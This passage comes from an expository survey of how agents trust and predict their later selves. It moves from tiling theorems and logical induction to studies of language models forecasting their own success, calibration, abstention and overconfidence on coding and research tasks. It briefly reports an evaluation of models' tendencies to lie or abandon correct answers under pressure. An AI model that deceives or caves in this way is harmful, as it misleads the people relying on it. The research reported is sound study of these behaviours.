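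5. The program knows that it will take the action that looks best in this way. So the supposition in step 3 adds nothing, and leaving itself free is worth at least as much as hard-wiring valve 2.

Step 3 requires the program to know, or overestimate, how good its choice will be, though it does not have to know which valve it will open. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. They consider the assumption rather strong, and close to violating the principle that an agent should be able to trust a later self whose actions it cannot predict.

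Suppose the program expects a value of 0.8 from opening valve 2 and 0.6 from opening valve 1, but has not yet compared these estimates. If it assigns each valve a 50% chance of being favoured by tomorrow's comparison, it expects only 0.7 from leaving the choice open. It would therefore prefer to hard-wire valve 2, even though it would have opened valve 2 anyway. With two valves it could make the comparison immediately, but with millions of possible settings it might have to decide about the wiring before comparing them all.

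The assumption also allows the program to be overconfident. A program that greatly overestimates how good its later choices will be satisfies step 3 and will leave itself alone. The theorem therefore shows when an agent will not want to change itself, but not that this is wise.

Demski and colleagues hope that logical induction can give a more realistic account of an agent that has not finished calculating. However, UDT evaluates every action by the agent's earliest credences, and an inductor's earliest probabilities can be almost anything. A planner that works with belief states, like the woman listening for the tiger, also needs a probability for each belief state she might reach. At any time, an inductor gives probabilities to only finitely many sentences, and a sentence listing all of those probabilities would be much longer than any of those sentences. So an inductor can forecast its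 later probability for one claim, but not its whole later belief state. Sam Eisenstat has proposed a modified inductor that deals with this problem, but Demski and colleagues only conjecture that a good theorem about trust will follow.

### Errors that disappear on average

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a self-published note, weakens the assumption in step 3. If the program may underestimate its later choice by up to ε, the rest of the argument still works, except that the program may prefer rewiring itself by up to ε. The note then considers an agent that faces the same decision repeatedly and learns from its rewards. Under further conditions on how the agent learns, its average error and its average preference for rewiring both approach zero.

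A low average error can hide occasional large errors. Suppose the program badly underestimates its later self in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. It makes only 10 such errors in the first 1,000 rounds and 20 in the first million, so its average error approaches zero. But the errors never stop, and if the program can permanently change itself in any round, a single error may be enough to cause a bad change.

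The note also has to assume that the program's choice today is no evidence about its choice tomorrow. To show why, it gives an example in which one action is worth 0.9 if the agent does the right thing on the other occasion and 0.2 if it does the wrong thing. A second action is worth 0.8 or 0.1 in the same two cases, so the first is better by 0.1 either way. But if taking the first action is a sure sign that the agent will do the wrong thing on the other occasion, and taking the second is a sure sign that it will do the right thing, the first is worth 0.2 and the second 0.8.

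The note suggests two ways to avoid this assumption. One is to consider only situations in which the action the agent actually takes would be best whatever it did on the other occasion, but these may not include the best situation overall. The other is for the agent to commit to trying every combination of actions repeatedly, though less and less often, which doesn't help someone who faces a decision only once.

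### Agents that learn to predict their own actions

Other researchers treat links between an agent's choices as something it can learn and use. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes Bayesian agents that predict their own actions as well as what they will observe. An ordinary Bayesian agent has hypotheses about its environment and treats its own choices as separate from it. The agents in the paper have hypotheses about whole universes that include both the environment and their own actions, so each action they take is evidence about what kind of agent they are.

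Suppose a woman thinks she is equally likely to keep 90% or 30% of her resolutions. Her credence that she will keep the next one is then 0.60. After she keeps three in a row, her credence in the 90% rate rises to 0.96, and her credence that she will keep the next resolution rises to 0.88. She has learned about her future self by observing her own conduct, whereas a logical inductor can learn about its future probabilities by computing for longer.

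Such an agent can also treat its own choice as evidence about others like it. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, two copies of an agent each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Whatever its copy does, an agent gets more by defecting. But an agent that expects its copy to choose as it does will value cooperating at 3 and defecting at 1, so it will cooperate. Philosophers who hold that only the causal effects of a choice matter think this is a mistake.

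Meulemans and colleagues prove that an agent's predictions, including those about itself, converge to the true probabilities if one of its hypotheses describes the actual universe. This condition, known as a "grain of truth", does not require the future to resemble the past. If several such agents interact, each eventually acts in a way that is nearly optimal according to its own beliefs.

The condition is hard to meet. If the woman actually keeps her resolutions in the morning and breaks them in the evening, both of her hypotheses are false, and no amount of evidence will make her predictions right for each occasion. An agent that reasons about itself faces another difficulty, because its predictions influence what it does. A true hypothesis about its universe must therefore describe an agent that makes those same predictions. If other agents in the universe are predicting this agent, the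 hypothesis must describe their predictions too.

To meet the condition, Meulemans and colleagues give their ideal agents a prior that assigns some credence to every computable universe, and more to simpler ones. They use a mathematical device called a reflective oracle to include universes that contain other agents of the same kind, and these agents can predict one another without contradiction. No computer could carry out this reasoning exactly, because even the standard version of such a prior is uncomputable, as Garrabrant and colleagues note. Logical inductors can run on a computer, though slowly.

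Convergence also concerns only what the agent does and observes, so the agent may remain wrong about actions it never takes. For example, a researcher who always lets a colleague decide for her after she has dinner with a persuasive salesman will learn to predict that she hands the decision over. She will get no evidence about whether she could have resisted him, so she might keep handing over these decisions for years because of a forecast she never tests.

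## Language models that predict their own success

The guarantees for logical inductors and ideal Bayesian agents hold only in the long run, but anyone can test a working language model's forecasts today by asking the model how likely it is to complete a task, letting it try, and comparing the forecast with the result. A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. Companies now use such models as agents that search the web or repair software.

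Suppose a model gains 1 if it succeeds at a task and loses 1 if it fails. It forecasts a 0.7 chance of success, but its true success rate on such tasks is 0.4. It expects to gain 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 by accepting, but on average it loses 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. It should accept only if its chance of success is above 0.5, so its wrong forecast leads it to accept a task it should decline, just as misjudging her hearing hurt the woman listening for the tiger.

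A forecaster is *calibrated* if its stated probabilities match its success rates. For example, it succeeds at 70% of the tasks it gives a 0.7 chance of success. It *discriminates* if it gives higher forecasts to its successes than to its failures. The usual measure of discrimination, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

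A model can be calibrated without being able to discriminate between tasks, and the reverse. Take ten tasks, of which a model will solve four. If it forecasts 0.4 for every task, it is calibrated but does not discriminate, so it declines all ten and earns nothing. If it instead forecasts 0.85 for the four it will solve and 0.6 for the other six, it ranks the tasks perfectly. But its forecasts are too high, averaging 0.7, so it accepts all ten and loses 2. Someone who knew its record could tell it to accept only tasks with forecasts above 0.7, and it would then gain 4. A stricter cut-off can therefore make up for overconfidence, but no cut-off helps a model that cannot tell the tasks apart.

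These tests measure how well a model predicts its behaviour or its accuracy. They do not measure justification or self-knowledge in the philosophers' sense, because a correct answer can be a lucky guess. One task in *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) has a model predict the probabilities it will give to two actions in an ethical dilemma once it has reasoned step by step. A model could predict these probabilities perfectly even if its reasoning was bad.

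### Forecasting one's own answers

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained models to estimate, before answering a question, the probability that they would answer it correctly. They called this P(IK), for "I know". For each trivia question, they had the model generate 30 answers and trained it to predict the share that were correct. A model can have a high success rate without knowing the answer. In an example they credit to Owain Evans, a model asked for a composite number between 1 and 100 could be right about 75% of the time by picking numbers at random.

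Their largest model was well calibrated on new trivia questions and had an AUROC of 0.86. When they tested it on story completion without further training, it predicted a low chance of success on almost every item, and its AUROC was only 0.61. Training it on that task as well raised the AUROC to 0.85. So good forecasts on one kind of question were weak evidence of good forecasts on another.

The forecasts also responded to new information. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, the model estimated an 18% chance that it would answer correctly. When it was also given a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame, its estimate was 78%. But the model made this second forecast only after it had the article, whereas a planner like the man with the locked safe has to know before reading that it will help.

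A model might make good forecasts just by judging how hard a question is for anyone. To check this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models, A and B, trained on different texts. On the questions that only A answered correctly, A's average forecast was 0.46 and B's was 0.41. On those that only B answered correctly, B's was 0.48 and A's was 0.41. The forecasts therefore contained a little information about the particular model.

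In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) made this comparison their main test. They asked models about properties of answers they had not yet given, such as whether the next number they wrote would be even. They trained two models on a record of the first model's behaviour, then compared how well each predicted that model's behaviour on new kinds of questions. Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a more capable model, predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 31.8% of the time. With the roles reversed, GPT-4o was correct 49.4% of the time and Llama 36.6%.

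More training examples did not close the gap. As a further control, the researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on another model's answers, with no questions about itself in the training data. Its self-predictions then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7%, so GPT-4o was not just repeating a memorised description of itself.

Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may do this by internally computing its answer and then reading off the property. That would explain why their models failed to predict the length of a long response or the main character of a story they would write. It would also limit the method's use in planning, because a planner most needs a forecast when it can't yet work out the answer. The advantage also disappeared when the task was to predict whether a model would give way to hints or to follow-up questions such as "Are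 you sure?". Llama predicted itself with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama with 76.5%. Of the tests, this is the closest to foreseeing that a persuasive salesman will change one's mind.

Later work disputes how much the original advantage in self-prediction shows. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the objection that models are better at predicting models similar to them, and that every model is most similar to itself. When *Would this change your answer?* (2026) repeated the comparison with two smaller models, neither model predicted itself better than the other model did. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) found that Qwen2.5-72B was better than Llama3-70B at predicting whether Llama3-70B would be right.

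*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) is the broadest test so far and includes several models from 2026. It uses nine evaluations of behaviour, such as lying or abandoning a correct answer under pressure. Even when a model saw the exact test questions, its predictions about itself had a correlation of only 0.24 with what it did. Its predictions about "capable AI agents in general" had a slightly higher correlation, 0.28. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were no better than smaller models at identifying tendencies of their own.

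One of the nine evaluations tested whether models could predict which subjects they would do well in. A model's predictions about itself correlated with its results at 0.43, while the average results of other models correlated with them at 0.83. This is weak evidence against self-knowledge, because models mostly do badly in the same subjects, so there was little to know about any one model in particular. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) makes a similar point about tests that look for signals of correctness inside a model. A planner who only wants an accurate forecast should still consult the other models' results.

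Blandfort and Pawar also trained models on records of the models' own behaviour. This improved some narrow predictions but changed the behaviour, so the trained models' predictions partly described how they had behaved before training.

### Declining a task when failure is costly

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, tested whether models act on forecasts of their own success. They first asked for forecasts on 1,140 short programming tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were better than chance at telling the tasks they would solve from those they would fail. More capable models were generally no better at telling them apart, except within the Claude family.

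They then offered each model a series of nine programming contracts. A correct solution earned $1 and an incorrect one cost $1. For each contract, the model stated its chance of success and accepted or declined. If it accepted, it wrote the program and learned the result. It could see its earlier contracts when considering the next one. The researchers ran 512 such series and chose the tasks so that a model could solve half of them. A model that accepted everything or declined everything would earn nothing on average, while a model with perfect foresight would earn 50 cents per contract.

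Experience of failure affected the models very differently. GPT 4.1 hardly changed its forecasts and still earned about nothing. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half of the contracts by the fifth one, and its profits rose. It gained mainly by being stricter, like the model in the ten-task example that accepts only above 0.7, and had not become better at telling which tasks it could solve. After eight contracts, every model's average forecast was still above 50%.

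Barkan and colleagues found that the models' decisions were approximately rational *given their forecasts*. At each level of profit so far, a model consistently accepted contracts above some cut-off and declined those below it. If the cut-off is p, accepting and declining are equally good there, so

p · u(w + 1) + (1 − p) · u(w − 1) = u(w),

where w is the profit so far and u is its value to the model. With a cut-off of 0.8, for instance, losing a dollar counts four times as much as gaining one. The researchers conclude that the models are averse to risk and that they decide badly because their forecasts are too high.

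Another possible explanation for a high cut-off is that the model discounts its own forecasts, as Briggs recommends for unreliable later beliefs, without changing the numbers it states. If its forecasts of 0.8 come true only half the time, then 0.8 is the right cut-off for someone who cares only about average profit. The models were instructed to decline when not confident and to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence, which encouraged such discounting.

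Two features of the design limit the result. The researchers mostly used tasks that all the models could solve or that none could, so a model could forecast well with only a general sense of difficulty. They also had to switch off the models' step-by-step reasoning, because a model could otherwise have solved the task while making its forecast.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, reached a less favourable conclusion about decisions. Their models could answer a question or abstain. A correct answer earned 1, a wrong one cost λ, and abstaining earned nothing. A model with confidence c should answer if c − (1 − c)λ is at least 0, which means

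c ≥ λ / (1 + λ).

The cut-off is 0.5 with a penalty of 1, about 0.91 with a penalty of 10, and about 0.99 with a penalty of 100. Yet the models almost never abstained, however high the penalty. On a set of very hard expert questions with penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-mini's average stated confidence was 0.67, and only 26% of its decisions followed the rule. Telling models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

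The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Wang and colleagues found that models' decisions mostly matched their stated confidence when penalties were low, and the penalty in Barkan's contracts was 1. The models Barkan tested also learned from their losses. So the evidence that models act rationally on their forecasts comes from repeated, low-stakes decisions and should not be extended to a single decision where failure would carry a very large penalty.

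A simple remedy for the failure to abstain is to apply the rule from outside the model. Wang and colleagues did this using each model's stated confidence, which raised GPT-5-mini's average score, scaled for the size of the penalty, from −0.54 to −0.09. But if the stated confidence is too high, the rule will still allow some answers that the model should have withheld. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) gives a reason for caution here, since it found that a model's stated confidence was a better guide to whether it would then stand by its answer than to whether the answer was right.

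### Revising the forecast during the work

In a third experiment, Barkan and colleagues gave ten models 499 software repairs that required many steps. After each command a model ran, it stated its chance of eventually succeeding. The researchers expected the forecasts to improve as the models became familiar with the problem, but most models' forecasts did not. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident on average. Their ability to distinguish tasks they would solve from tasks they would fail improved at first and then fell below its starting level, because their confidence rose quickly on the tasks they would solve and more slowly on the others. Models that could reason step by step did no better than the rest.

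Under the expectation principle, a forecaster who can see that her forecast will rise should raise it now. But if a Sonnet model raised its early forecasts to match its later ones, it would become less accurate. The later forecasts are further from the truth, so the model should discount them.

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, found the opposite drift. They ran three newer models on 100 difficult software repairs and had a separate copy of each model forecast the result at several points. The copy could read the code but not run it.

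| Model | Actual success rate | Forecast a quarter of the way | Halfway | Three quarters | Review of the finished repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.35 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.22 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.61 |

If a forecaster were calibrated, all the averages in each row would equal the actual success rate. Instead, these forecasts fell during the work and rose again when a copy saw a finished repair. They fell about as much on runs that succeeded as on runs that failed, so the drop did not help predict failure. Claude's forecasts fell slightly more on successful runs. A program that stopped work whenever Claude's forecast was low would have discarded many good repairs.

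In one case, a copy of the model that was shown only the task estimated a 45% chance of success and wrote that the solution depended on a technical detail it could not look up. A copy that was shown the finished repair, which had failed, described the code as plausible and estimated 82%. For all three models, forecasts made before any work distinguished successes from failures slightly better than ordinary reviews did, but with 100 tasks the differences could be due to chance.

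Asking the reviewer to look for bugs lowered the forecasts. For GPT-5.2-Codex, it lowered them equally for good and bad repairs, so subtracting a fixed amount from every forecast would have been at least as useful. For the other two models, it lowered them more for bad repairs, which would make the forecasts better at distinguishing good repairs from bad ones, but the difference could be due to chance.

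Forecasts made halfway through an attempt seem to be useful for some tasks but not others. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied five models answering hard questions, mostly by searching the web. Halfway through, the models' average stated confidence was 77%, but only 31% of the attempts succeeded. The AUROC of their confidence was at most 0.60 at that point, but it reached 0.85 once they had an answer.

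Li and colleagues attribute the late improvement to changes of direction. On one set of questions, the model abandoned its line of search at least once in 87% of attempts, so its earlier confidence was about a search it didn't finish. This partly excuses the poor discrimination, because even a perfect reasoner might be unable to tell good attempts from bad ones halfway through if success depends on a search she hasn't thought of yet. It doesn't excuse an average stated confidence of 77%, because a reasoner who knew her success rate could at least have given 31%.

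On command-line tasks, where early actions change the files that later ones depend on, models changed direction less often. Halfway through, their AUROC was between 0.66 and 0.78. For web research, Li and colleagues recommend letting the model finish and starting again if its final confidence is low. With a similar number of steps, this gave more correct answers than interrupting the model and having it reconsider whenever its confidence dropped.

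Final forecasts were much more informative in this study than in Kaddour's, where reviews of finished repairs had an AUROC of only 0.51 to 0.58. One likely reason is that Li's models had done the work and checked their own findings, while Kaddour's reviewers could only read someone else's code.

### Training forecasts on final results

Most attempts to train a model's confidence score it on whether its current answer or step is correct. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, instead scored each forecast on whether the whole attempt succeeded. If c is the forecast and Y is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the reward is

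1 − (c − Y)².

A model gets the highest average score by stating its true chance of success. If that chance is 0.4, a forecast of 0.7 scores 0.4 × 0.91 + 0.6 × 0.51 = 0.67 on average, while a forecast of 0.4 scores 0.4 × 0.64 + 0.6 × 0.84 = 0.76.

Hathidara trained a small model in this way on tasks in a simulated household. The average gap between its stated probabilities and its success rates fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and it did not get worse at the tasks. Its early discrimination improved less. AUROC rose by 0.05 to 0.10, compared with 0.02 for a model that learned only to state its confidence in the right format.

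An overall AUROC can rise for reasons other than foresight. In a separate experiment on recorded attempts, a formula that used only the number of steps so far and the length of the output did better than the trained forecasts in two of three environments. Hathidara therefore also compared successes and failures on the same task. The trained model's forecasts could identify tasks it was likely to fail from the first step, but they were much worse at distinguishing good attempts from bad ones at the same task. The forecasts can therefore help the model decide which tasks to decline, but they give little guidance on when to abandon an attempt.
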